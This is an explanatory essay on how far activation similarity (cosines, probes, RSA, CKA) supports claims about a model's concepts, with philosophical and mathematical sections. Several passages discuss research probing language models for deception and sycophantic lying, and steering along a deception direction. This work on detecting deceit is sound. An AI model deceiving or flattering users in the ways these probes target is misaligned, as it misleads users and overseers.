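# How far vector similarity in activations can justify claims about a model's concepts

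## Activation vectors, similarity measures and kinds of claim about concepts

A neural network turns every input into long lists of numbers before producing an output. Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of such networks, compare these lists to work out what a network represents. When two lists point in nearly the same direction, researchers often conclude that the network represents the same concept in both cases. Neuroscientists reason similarly about patterns of brain activity, and several of the similarity measures come from neuroscience. Researchers in both fields disagree about how much such similarity proves.

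A researcher might record a language model's activations while it plays a dishonest salesman and while it plays an honest one, then subtract the second average from the first. The result is a vector, which gives a direction in the space of possible activations. The researcher then computes a second vector in the same way, from replies that hide a coding mistake and replies that admit it. If the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the researcher might conclude that the model has one concept of deceit.

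The conclusion can be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. Both vectors might track something that occurs alongside deceit in these prompts, such as a conflict between two people's interests. Or they might track deceit accurately but play no part in how the model produces a lie.

### Vectors, directions and probes

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word). In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, each token's vector has 8,192 numbers at every layer. Most language models are transformers, and most work on them takes its vectors from the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel. The stream starts as the token's embedding, the vector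 that the model looks up for that token. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole residual stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So the 500th number in an activation vector has no meaning of its own, and there is no reason to compare it with the 500th number in another model's vector. The rotation preserves angles within a single model, which is one reason to work with them.

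The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 12 + 12 = 24. It grows with the length of the vectors, so cosine similarity divides the lengths out:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Both vectors here have length 5, and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96.

Two directions with a cosine of 0.8 are about 37 degrees apart, which is a substantial difference. If both are scaled to length 1, the second has a component of length 0.8 along the first and a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it. Similarity is also not transitive, since two directions that each have a cosine of 0.8 with a third can have a cosine as low as 0.28 with each other.

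The salesman arrow is a difference-of-means direction. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general recipe. Fix a layer and a token position, write $h(x)$ for the activation vector of example $x$, and collect a set $C^+$ of examples with some property and a set $C^-$ without it. Then

$$d=\frac{1}{|C^+|}\sum_{x\in C^+}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|C^-|}\sum_{x\in C^-}h(x)$$

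The subtraction cancels what the two sets share on average and keeps every average difference between them, including any the researcher didn't have in mind. The direction's name can hide these other differences. For example, the same paper follows earlier work in defining an "operational safety-refusal direction" as the average for harmful prompts minus the average for benign ones, although this definition doesn't depend on whether the model refuses.

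Careful researchers therefore try to make the two sets differ in only one respect. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, borrowed such a design to study deception. They put each of 306 true facts into two conversations, one with an instruction that the assistant is honest and one with an instruction that it is deceptive. The assistant's reply stops five words short of the end ("The planet Pluto was reclassified as"), so it could still become a truth or a lie. The averages include only activations from the tokens of this unfinished reply. Since the reply is identical in both conversations, its wording cannot explain a difference between the averages, although the word "deceptive" in the instruction still can.

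A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to read a property from activations. The usual kind is logistic regression, which fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

comes out high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones. The vector $w$ is itself a direction, perpendicular to the boundary between the classes. A difference-of-means direction also works as a probe if one takes the dot product of each new activation with it and uses the result as a score. Researchers commonly grade probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1.

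Different methods can extract different directions from the same data. Bajwa and Poesio read a cosine near 1 between two probes as the same direction up to scale, and a cosine well below 1 as a real difference. This is geometrically correct, but probes with different directions can still behave similarly. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that their data from Llama-3.3-70B varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Two probes can differ greatly along the other dimensions and still sort the examples almost identically. When Ying and colleagues weighted each dimension by how much the test data varied along it, the adjusted cosine between two probes explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe from one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

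### Comparing whole patterns of similarity

None of this helps much in comparing two different systems. Two models' vectors may have different numbers of dimensions, and even when the numbers match, the axes don't correspond. Neuroscientists had already met this problem when comparing brain recordings with computer models. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed comparing the distances between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves, which avoids having to decide first which unit of the model corresponds to which channel of the recording.

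Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems in three steps. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) lays them out for brain data, and they work the same way for networks. First, researchers present the same inputs to both systems and record each system's activation vector for each input. Second, within each system, they compute the distance between the vectors for every pair of inputs, using a measure such as Euclidean distance or 1 minus the correlation, and put the results in a table. Third, they correlate the two tables. No step requires matching units in one system to units in the other.

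Suppose the inputs are pictures of a cat, a dog and a car.

| Pair | Distance in system A | Rank in A | Distance in system B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| cat–car | 0.9 | 3 | 0.7 | 2 |
| dog–car | 0.8 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 |

Both systems put the cat closest to the dog. They disagree about which animal is further from the car. The usual way to turn this into a score is Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the sizes of the distances and keeps their order. With $m$ pairs, and $\delta$ for the difference between a pair's two ranks, it is

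$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum \delta^2}{m(m^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\,(0+1+1)}{3\cdot 8}=0.5$$

According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), this version of RSA counts two representations as similar when they rank pairs of inputs in the same order. The choice of correlation affects the result. An ordinary correlation on the raw distances would have given 0.93, because the same distance is small and the other two are large in both systems. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) generally recommends ranks because there is seldom reason to expect distances in one system to be a linear function of distances in another. Three inputs are far too few for a real study, since half of all possible orderings of their three pairs would score 0.5 or better against system A. The toolbox's demonstration uses 92 images, which give 4,186 pairs.

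The most popular alternative for artificial networks is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. Let $X$ be a table with one row per input and one column per neuron of the first network, and $Y$ the same for the second network. Subtract each column's mean. Then linear CKA is

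$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\;\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. With a single neuron on each side this is just the squared correlation between the two neurons. In general the numerator equals what one gets by writing out each network's table of dot products between inputs as one long list and taking the dot product of the two lists. CKA is thus a cosine again, one level up: *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between two centred similarity matrices. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either network's activations, or multiplying them all by one number, leaves it unchanged, while stretching some axes more than others does not.

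First-order similarity is the similarity between two vectors in one space, such as the cosine of 0.8 between the deceit arrows. RSA and CKA measure second-order similarity by comparing two patterns of similarities. *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations* (2019), which applied RSA to language models, traces the term to the "second-order isomorphism" that Shepard and Chipman described in 1970. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines a separate function for each level, one for comparing pairs of inputs within a network and one for comparing the two resulting matrices.

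The two kinds of measure can disagree completely. Rotating all of a network's two-dimensional activations by 90 degrees gives every vector a cosine of 0 with its original. The distances between inputs don't change, so RSA and CKA both equal 1. Conversely, adding the same very long vector to every activation in two unrelated networks of equal width gives the first network's vector for "cat" a cosine near 1 with the second network's vectors for both "cat" and "car". The Euclidean distances between inputs within each network don't change, so the RSA score based on them stays the same, even if it is low.

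An argument about one kind therefore needs separate support before it can be applied to the other. Because the residual stream can be rotated freely, a raw cosine between two separately trained models is meaningless, but RSA is unaffected. A proof that two unrelated networks can have matching distance tables would be a serious problem for RSA, but it wouldn't settle what a cosine between two directions in one model means.

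### Four claims about a concept

"The model represents deceit" can mean several things, and researchers disagree on which. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a strong assumption behind much probing work, that a model represents a property if and only if a classifier can consistently predict the property from its activations. In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues count activity as a representation to the extent that the expected content can be reliably decoded from it and that intervening on it also changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. Splitting "the model represents deceit" into separate claims makes the evidence easier to track.

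**Availability** is the claim that information about the concept can be read from the activations. For example, three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts. The reply is word for word the same in both conditions, so the activations over those words must carry information about whether the instruction contained "honest" or "deceptive".

The claim that information is available in the activations would be false if no classifier did better on new examples than it would if the information were absent. A failed linear probe refutes only a narrower claim, because the information may be at another layer or in a form that a linear classifier misses. Finding a direction does not establish availability, because the difference-of-means formula gives one for any two sets of prompts, including two random halves of the same set. The direction must also separate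 examples that were not used to compute it. Other readouts, such as the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into scores for words, support the same kind of claim.

Availability is the easiest of the four to establish. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that tree rings carry information about a tree's age. They can do this even if nothing in the tree is about age.

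A **tracking** claim is that a direction follows the concept itself from one context to another, rather than something that happened to go with it in the training examples. Bajwa and Poesio tested their probes on two further datasets. In the first, as in training, the honest and deceptive replies were identical and only the background instruction differed, and the best probe scored 0.992. In the second, the model played characters with a reason to lie and the replies themselves differed, and the five probes scored between 0.554 and 0.706. The direction therefore does not follow deception in general, at least in this 8-billion-parameter model. Researchers at Apollo Research, a safety lab, had earlier got 0.964 on the same role-play data with a similar probe on a 70-billion-parameter model, and Bajwa and Poesio think scale is a plausible reason for the gap.

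Probes do not always transfer well, even on larger models. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the larger model using five types of true and false statements (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). The probes scored above 0.95 on the type they were trained on and transferred well to the other four. They scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its original answer to agree with the user.

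A failure like this makes the tracking claim false for the tested direction, but the model may still have a general one. When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their datasets together, it did well on all of them, so there was a general direction that training on narrower datasets had not found. They also warn that narrow, domain-specific directions can exist even when two probes are very similar. The cosine of 0.8 between the salesman and the coding mistake is compatible with a component shared by both situations and a sizeable component specific to each.

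A tracking claim also has to specify its concept, which is hard. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on true and false statements that a model continued under instructions to play an honest or a deceptive person, and concluded that such probes detect the intent to deceive more than any pattern in the content. Ying and colleagues built a dataset that separates intent from content. The user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects a false statement, and a true one counts as the lie. Many people would not call that true statement a lie, so a probe that disagrees with the dataset's label may be tracking a valid concept that goes by another name.

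The third claim, **use**, is that the model's later computation depends on the representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes a criterion of this kind from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, which requires the system to use the information that its activations carry about a property to perform a given task. Probing cannot show whether it does. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the objection that correlations are easy to find, and one reply is to alter the activations and see what changes.

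Bajwa and Poesio added the deception direction to the residual stream and measured the effect in two ways. First, the model read an honest transcript and answered whether the assistant in it was being deceptive. Second, the model wrote its own reply, and another model graded how deceptive it was on a scale from 1 to 10. On the role-play data, their strongest push along the difference-of-means direction moved the model's verdict 35% of the way from its usual answer for honest transcripts to its usual answer for deceptive ones. The average grade for the model's own replies was 6.71 both before and after the push. Each average covers only 24 replies, and nobody checked the grading model against human judges, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result gives some support to the claim that the model uses this direction when it judges a transcript, but almost none to the claim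 that it uses the direction when it lies.

A use claim should name the behaviour it concerns. The claim is false if changing the representation leaves that behaviour unchanged, though a null result is weaker evidence when the change was small or when other components may carry the same information. *Representation in large language models* objects to tying the definition of representation to a task, because a representation ought to help explain behaviour across a range of tasks. That is a fair requirement for a theory of representation, but an experiment still has to measure a specific behaviour. Tracking also does not imply use. The general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found separates true from false statements in every domain they tried, but pushing the model's activations along it made its answers slightly worse.

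The last kind of claim, **sharing**, is that two models, two layers or two fine-tuned versions of a model have the same representation of a concept. *Rift* (2026) claims that deception has a "substantially shared linear geometry across models, formats, and languages". To make different models comparable, it describes each activation by its cosines to 48 anchors common to all the models. A probe trained on these 48-number codes from one model family can then run on the codes from another. *Rift* reports that the probe still detects deception when both the model family and the way of eliciting the lie change. Its most striking result is a perfect score in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German for a probe trained only on English lies. But agreement between languages is evidence about tracking, and the evidence for sharing is the transfer between model families.

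A high second-order score is weaker support than successful transfer, because two networks can score high without having learned anything in common. Cui and colleagues ruined two copies of an image-recognition network by adding different random noise to every parameter of each. On 20 images, the ruined copies had a first-layer CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the original network and a version fine-tuned on similar images. Images with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, even a random one. After Cui and colleagues subtracted the similarities already present in the images, the score fell to 0.43 for the ruined copies and 0.72 for the original and fine-tuned networks.

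Low scores can mislead as well. Lampinen and colleagues describe small networks that had all learned to perform the same difficult, nonlinear tasks reliably. RSA rated these networks less similar to one another than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. This is partly because a nonlinear function can have several solutions with different internal geometry, and partly because easy features account for more of the variance in activations. In a network that had learned one easy and one hard feature equally well, the easy one accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%.

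A claim that two models share a concept has to state what they share: the information, a direction under a stated mapping, or a role in producing behaviour. A claim about a direction is false if the mapping aligns the two models on one set of inputs but not on new inputs, or if a probe transferred through the mapping performs no better than chance. A claim about a role is false if the same intervention, translated from one model to the other, has a different effect in the second model.

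## Philosophical arguments about whether similarity fixes content

The claim that two models share a concept is a claim about content, the philosophers' term for what a representation is about. Similarity might give an internal state its content, in which case any two systems with the same pattern of similarities would have the same concepts. Or it might only be evidence of shared content, as similar symptoms are evidence of the same disease. Philosophers in the 1990s mostly argued about the first, stronger idea, while the more recent dispute about RSA is mostly about evidence.

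### The case for similarity

A brain can represent green without any part of it turning green, so a representation doesn't have to resemble its object. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that the resemblance lies in the relations instead. Whatever state a brain is in when someone thinks of a square, that state should be closer to the one for a rectangle than to the one for a flash of light. They called such a match a second-order isomorphism, because it holds between two sets of relations and not between a thing and its representation. In their experiment, people compared the shapes of US states in pairs, once from the names alone and once with the outlines in front of them. The two sets of judgements largely agreed, so people's memories had preserved how the shapes relate to one another. In premises, the argument is:

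1. An internal state need not share any property with the thing it represents.
2. A system that can tell which things are alike must preserve some of the relations among them.
3. So one can learn what a system represents by matching the relations among its states to the relations among things.

This conclusion is about evidence. It leaves open what makes a particular memory a memory of Oregon.

Edelman (1998), in *Representation is representation of similarities*, took the idea further for vision. Most theories at the time assumed that the brain stores the geometry of each shape it sees, which is hard to recover from an image on the retina. Edelman proposed that the brain records how similar a new shape is to a few reference shapes. An unfamiliar animal might be very like a cow, somewhat like a pig and hardly at all like a fish. (The cosines to 48 anchors in *Rift* describe activations in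 much the same way.) The argument has these steps:

1. Recognising and categorising objects requires knowing which shapes resemble which, and doesn't require a full reconstruction of any of them.
2. Similarities to a few reference shapes supply that knowledge.
3. If shapes that are similar in the world receive similar codes, the codes represent the shapes faithfully.
4. So to represent shapes is to represent their similarities.

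The third premise assumes that shapes have similarities "in the world", before anyone describes them. *The notion of distal similarity is ill defined* (1998), a commentary on Edelman's paper, denies this. A cow and a pig are similar only under some description, such as a list of measurements, so Edelman is mapping a second code onto the brain's code. The objection has limited force for shapes, since there are reasonable ways to measure them. It is more serious for concepts like deceit, because there is no agreed scale for how similar two cases are.

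The philosopher Paul Churchland made the most ambitious claim, about meaning in general. On this view a network's activation space is a space of meanings, and nearby points have similar meanings. Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, describes a version from 1998 in which a point gets its content from its position relative to all the other points that have content. In outline:

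1. Training leads a network to place inputs that it should treat alike near one another.
2. What a point means depends on where it lies among the other points.
3. Communication and explanation need only similar meanings, never identical ones.
4. So two people, or two networks, share a concept to the extent that it has a similar position in each of their spaces.

Some evidence supports the theory. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, point out that it would explain why different people judge similarity alike, and why people identify a word faster after seeing a related one. Position also matters causally, because the next layer of a network responds to where a point lies. A new input whose activation vector lies near those for familiar cats will therefore tend to have the effects that cats have. Kriegeskorte and Kievit rely on a related idea when they write that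 geometry captures both the information in a population of neurons and its format.

### What the dimensions mean

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore named Churchland's theory "state-space semantics" and attacked it in a 1992 book. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) restates their objection that distance measures similarity of meaning only once the axes have meanings, and that the theory has to explain where those meanings come from. Churchland had illustrated the theory with a space of faces, in which each axis stands for a feature. Distances in this space may predict which faces look alike if one of the axes is the width of the nose, but they no longer will if that axis is replaced with the weight of the face's owner.

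Someone who holds that similarity fixes content could say that an axis gets its meaning from its position in some further space, but would then have to explain what gives the axes of that space their meaning. Or they could say that the redness axis means redness because red things cause high values on it. Fodor and Lepore don't object to the second answer, but they ask why the state for "dog" shouldn't get its meaning from dogs in the same way. If it does, its position in the space plays no part in fixing its meaning.

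People's spaces also differ. Suppose one person believes that Nebraska is a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has an axis that the second person's lacks, and the theory has no rule for how much this difference affects whether they share the concept of Nebraska. Fodor and Lepore argue that this is the old problem of which beliefs belong to a concept, restated in geometrical terms.

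They also doubt that similarity of content would be much use even if someone defined it. Two things are always similar in some respect, and how they are similar can matter more than how much. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. A landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to the same landscape without one, and animals need to detect that difference. Likewise, two activation vectors can have a cosine of 0.99 while the component they don't share determines what the model does next.

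### Comparing networks by distances alone

Laakso and Cottrell thought they could answer the objection without saying what any axis means. They proposed that two points in different spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distances to the other points in their own spaces. These sets of distances can be compared even if the spaces have different numbers of dimensions. Neuroscientists adopted essentially the same procedure ten years later under the name RSA.

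They tested it on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a set of 12 readings of light at different wavelengths. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. The "real" encoding gave each reading as a number between 0 and 1. The "binary" encoding wrote the 12 readings as 96 zeros and ones, and the "gaussian" encoding spread each reading over five units. The "sequential" encoding gave only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627. The list was in order of colour, so this number still carried some information about the category.

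Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units (the units between input and output) on each encoding. They measured the Euclidean distance between the hidden activations for each of about 196,000 pairs of samples, then correlated these distances across networks. The correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding, and above 0.8 across the real, binary and gaussian encodings. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten hidden units had a mean correlation of 0.93 when they shared an encoding. The hidden distances correlated only weakly with the distances in the networks' own inputs (0.23 for the real encoding), so the hidden layers were not just reproducing the input distances.

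These results support the claim about numbers of units much better than the claim about sense organs. Contrary to Laakso and Cottrell's expectations, the three encodings that led to agreement were already similar. Distances in the real and gaussian inputs correlated at nearly 1, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. The sequential inputs were almost uncorrelated with the other three, and in the second experiment networks trained on them correlated with the "real" networks at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think the likely reason was a shorter training run. But even a high correlation would have been hard to interpret, because a network that receives only catalogue numbers has no access to light. If its distances had matched those of a "real" network, the most likely explanation would have been that both had learned the same five labels.

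Two spaces can be compared by the distances between the points in each, even if their dimensions differ. This refutes one part of Fodor and Lepore's 1992 argument, which made identical dimensions a necessary condition for comparison. Fodor and Lepore answered in 1999 that the axes of a neural space are neurons, whereas the axes of a semantic space are properties such as redness, so a method for matching brain states needn't match meanings. In their example, two people both place rocks by hardness, colour and weight, but one of them also has an axis for how alive a thing is, and places rocks high on it. Their concepts of a rock seem to differ, even though one person's space contains the other's.

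This example works against Churchland's remark about fitting one space inside another, but it is a weaker objection to comparing distances. If the second person thinks that rocks are alive and bricks are not, rocks and bricks will be further apart in that person's space, and the comparison will detect this as long as the test set includes both. But an axis on which everything has the same value adds nothing to any distance, so someone who believes that everything is alive could have the same distances as someone with no concept of life.

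Another difficulty is that the comparison depends on labels. Laakso and Cottrell assume that one can label each point with the stimulus that produced it, since otherwise one could not know which distance in one network to compare with which in the other. These labels record causal relations between the world and the network, which Fodor and Lepore said the theory would have to fall back on. A defender of Churchland could accept this and say that causes determine what a state is about, while distances determine how the system groups that thing with others. That seems reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that similarity fixes content by itself.

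### The dispute about RSA

When neuroscientists took up the method, the question changed from what constitutes meaning to what a match between two tables of distances is evidence for. Roskies (2021) gives a qualified defence of the method in *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging*. Philosophers distinguish a representation's content from its vehicle, the physical state that carries the content and has causal effects. Brain scanners record changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, not the vehicles themselves. Each voxel contains a great many neurons, and no later brain process takes a voxel's signal as input. Roskies therefore calls voxel patterns "proxy vehicles", which indicate where to look for the real ones.

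Roskies considers another gap more serious. A match between tables shows that information is present, but not that any later process uses it, so Roskies calls the patterns that RSA finds "provisional representations". Links to behaviour can narrow the gap. In a study Roskies cites, Charest and colleagues found that differences between people's brain geometries predicted differences in how they judged the similarity of familiar objects. This is still a correlation, but one we would expect if people used the geometry to make the judgements.

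Roskies also argues that psychologists already accept weaker evidence. In 1971, Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found that the time people need to decide whether two drawings show the same object grows in proportion to the angle between them. Psychologists inferred that people rotate a mental representation of the object, although they could learn nothing about its vehicle from reaction times. The comparison is fair about vehicles, but the inferred rotation explains behaviour, whereas most RSA studies, as Roskies acknowledges, have no behaviour to explain.

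The problem of proxy vehicles mostly disappears for artificial networks, because researchers can record the same numbers that the next layer receives. The problem of use remains, but Roskies notes that causes are much easier to test in an artificial network than in a brain.

Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, rejects the inference from matching geometry to similar content, which Roskies allows. People recognise objects mainly by shape, while many image-recognition networks rely on texture. Yet the geometry of these networks can match that of the human inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects, about as well as the geometry of other networks does. This can happen because objects with similar textures often also have similar shapes, which is known as the mimic effect. Grujičić concludes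 that many different assignments of content fit the same geometry. Roskies concedes in a footnote that RSA cannot rule out other interpretations with the same geometry, so the two disagree mainly about how strongly a match supports a claim about content before anyone has tested the alternatives. The texture case favours Grujičić because researchers had overlooked a real rival interpretation.

Grujičić's other argument concerns mechanism, the parts and activities that produce a capacity. Researchers who use RSA must choose a measure of distance, and different measures treat different features of the activations as important. Correlation ignores the overall level of activity in a region, while Euclidean distance counts it. Ramírez and colleagues scanned people as they looked at faces turned to five angles. They compared the hypothesis that each neuron in a face-selective area prefers a single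 view with the hypothesis that each responds equally to mirror-image views, such as 45 degrees left and 45 degrees right. The data favoured the single-view hypothesis when analysed with correlation, but fitted both hypotheses equally well when analysed with Euclidean distance.

Correlation ignores the overall level of activity and Euclidean distance includes it, so the right measure depends on whether later brain areas respond to that level. Researchers seldom check whether they do, so a good match between a network and a brain does not establish that they work in the same way. Grujičić suggests testing whether the similarity of several networks' geometries predicts how similar their mistakes are on unusual images such as silhouettes. Altering the activity itself would be a better test.

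Kieval defends RSA in a way that doesn't depend on knowing what the model or brain represents. All scientific models idealise, for example by assuming frictionless planes, and a false assumption can be useful if it brings out a causal pattern. Kieval's example is a chess game on a screen. One could in principle predict the next screen from the pixels, but it is far more efficient to recognise the pieces, which are patterns in the pixels, and work out a good move. On Kieval's account, RSA tests whether a model and a brain share a causal pattern, such as a division of inputs into animals and inanimate things. If they do, experiments on the model can teach us about the brain, even if nobody can say exactly what either represents.

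Grujičić's texture case is also a problem for this account. If a researcher gives a picture of a cat the texture of an elephant's skin, a network that relies on texture and a person who relies on shape will respond differently, so they don't have the same causal pattern for that input. Kieval could reply that they share a coarser pattern, because both separate animals from tools in ordinary photographs. But a sufficiently coarse pattern is easy to share, so claiming that two systems share it supports few predictions about new cases. Kieval also expects systems that solve similar tasks to develop the same patterns. That is at best a tendency, since networks can provably compute the same function with very different internal geometries.

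The account is still useful because it implies something testable. If two systems share a causal pattern, the same manipulation should have corresponding effects in both. Researchers can test this by intervening on both systems, but not by correlating their tables of distances.

### Information, use and error

The main rival to these views explains content by what a representation does for the system that has it. Harding sets three conditions for saying that part of a language model represents a property: its activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Roskies lists similar requirements for representations in the brain, including that they have a function in the system and can be wrong.

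The requirement about error separates representation from mere correlation. Roskies describes how it might apply to RSA. Part of the visual cortex seems to arrange animals by how predatory they are. Suppose someone sees a picture of a mouse, and the activity in that area falls among the patterns for lions and bears, while the mouse's position is normal in other areas. We could then say that the person has misrepresented the mouse as dangerous, with more confidence if the person also ran away.

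A state that is supposed to be about a mouse might lie among the states for dangerous animals. If position alone fixes content, the state means "dangerous animal" and is not a mistake. Counting it as a mistake about the mouse requires a standard from outside the geometry, such as what caused the state or what function it serves. In a language model, researchers can look for such a standard by intervening. They change an activation so that it carries the wrong value for a property, then check whether the model behaves as it would if the input had that value.

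### A direction that separates true from false sentences

Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model along which true sentences score high and false ones score low, even on topics they didn't use to find it. They find a similar direction in a second model. The distances between sentences in one model correlate at 0.9 with the distances between the same sentences in the other, and nobody has yet intervened on either model.

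The direction works on new sentences, so someone holding any of the positions considered here can accept the availability claim. The evidence doesn't establish the use claim under any of these positions, because nobody has measured the effect of changing the direction. The positions differ on tracking and sharing. None of these authors discusses this exact case, so the table gives what their arguments imply.

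| Position | Does the direction track truth? | Do the two models share the concept? |
|---|---|---|
| Shepard and Chipman, Edelman | Yes, if distances between activations match how similar the sentences are with respect to truth | Yes |
| Churchland | Yes, if its position among the model's other concepts is right for truth | Yes, to a high degree |
| Fodor and Lepore | Not on the strength of the geometry | No, only their neural states are similar |
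| Roskies | Provisionally | Provisionally |
| Grujičić | Not until someone excludes properties that go along with truth | No |
| Kieval | Undecided | They share a causal pattern, whatever its content |
| Harding | Not until there is evidence of use and of possible error | Not until both models pass the same tests |

Truth is a hard case for views that rely on similarity alone, because it has so little structure. If a model's activations for true and false sentences form two equally tight groups, swapping the labels "true" and "false" leaves the distances unchanged, so researchers cannot tell from the distances which group is which. Churchland could appeal to how the two groups relate to everything else in the model, but then researchers would have to compare far more than a thousand or so test sentences.

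The positions differ most in practice over how they explain errors. Suppose the sentence "People use only ten per cent of their brains", a false claim that many people believe, scores high on a proposed truth direction. The model may represent truth and be mistaken about brains, or the direction may track what people commonly say, in which case the high score is correct. Both readings fit the same activations and distances, so researchers would need to test how the model uses the claim. If the model relies on it when answering medical questions, and stops doing so when they push the activation towards the false end, that favours the first reading. If the model only becomes less likely to repeat the phrase, the direction probably tracks popularity.

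The general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found is a real case of this kind. Its success across domains is good evidence, by most of these standards, that it tracks truth. But it does not yet qualify as a representation of truth by Harding's standards, because pushing activations along it did not improve the model's answers.

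## Mathematical results: how far a network's function fixes its similarities

Suppose a linear network has a hidden layer of two neurons, and two inputs produce the activation vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) in that layer. Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so their cosine is 0. If we multiply every weight leading into the first neuron by 3 and divide every weight leading out of it by 3, the vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dot product is now 9 − 1 = 8 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 8/10, or 0.8. The division cancels the multiplication, so the network's output is unchanged for every input.

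Shrinking the first coordinate by a factor of 3 would have given a cosine of −0.8. In general, scaling it by $s$ gives $(s^2-1)/(s^2+1)$, which can be any number between −1 and 1. The network's behaviour therefore doesn't determine whether these two vectors point in similar or opposite directions. Researchers have proved how far this freedom extends in simple networks and what removes it, but they disagree about how much of it real networks have.

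### Any invertible matrix

A linear network with one hidden layer computes $W_2W_1x$, and its hidden vector is $h=W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$W_2W_1x=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x$$

The hidden vector is now $Qh$ and the output is the same. The dot product of two hidden vectors changes from $h_i^{\top}h_j$ to $h_i^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,h_j$. If $Q$ is a rotation, $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity matrix and the dot products stay the same. If $Q$ is a rotation combined with a uniform scaling, every dot product is multiplied by the same factor and the cosines stay the same. Any other $Q$ changes the angles between some vectors, as the $Q$ in the example does by stretching one axis by a factor of 3 and leaving the other unchanged.

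Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, described this problem for the word vectors of older language models such as word2vec. Training fits only the product of two matrices, one for words and one for their contexts, so it leaves $Q$ free. They calculate that word vectors with $d$ dimensions have $d(d+1)/2-1$ degrees of freedom that affect cosines but not the fit, or 45,149 for 300 dimensions. One set of word vectors may therefore score higher than another on a word-similarity test largely because training happened to return a different solution that fits equally well.

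If a probe with weights $w$ reads a property from $h$, a probe with weights $(Q^{-1})^{\top}w$ gives exactly the same score on $Qh$. So an availability claim about a linear network holds for any choice of $Q$, but the angle between two probe directions can change with $Q$. The directions for the dishonest salesman and the hidden coding mistake could have a cosine of 0.8, 0 or −0.8 without changing anything the network does.

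### Solutions that fix the similarity matrix

These freedoms would matter less if training always led to the same solution. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly when it would for linear networks with one hidden layer. Among all the weights that reach the lowest possible training error, they identified four overlapping classes. In the table, $X$ holds all the training inputs and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squared entries.

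| Class of solution | What it minimises besides training error | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost any |
| Least-squares | $\|W_2W_1\|^2$ | Almost any |
| Minimum representation-norm | $\|W_1X\|^2+\|W_2\|^2$ | Unique |
| Minimum weight-norm | $\|W_1\|^2+\|W_2\|^2$ | Unique |

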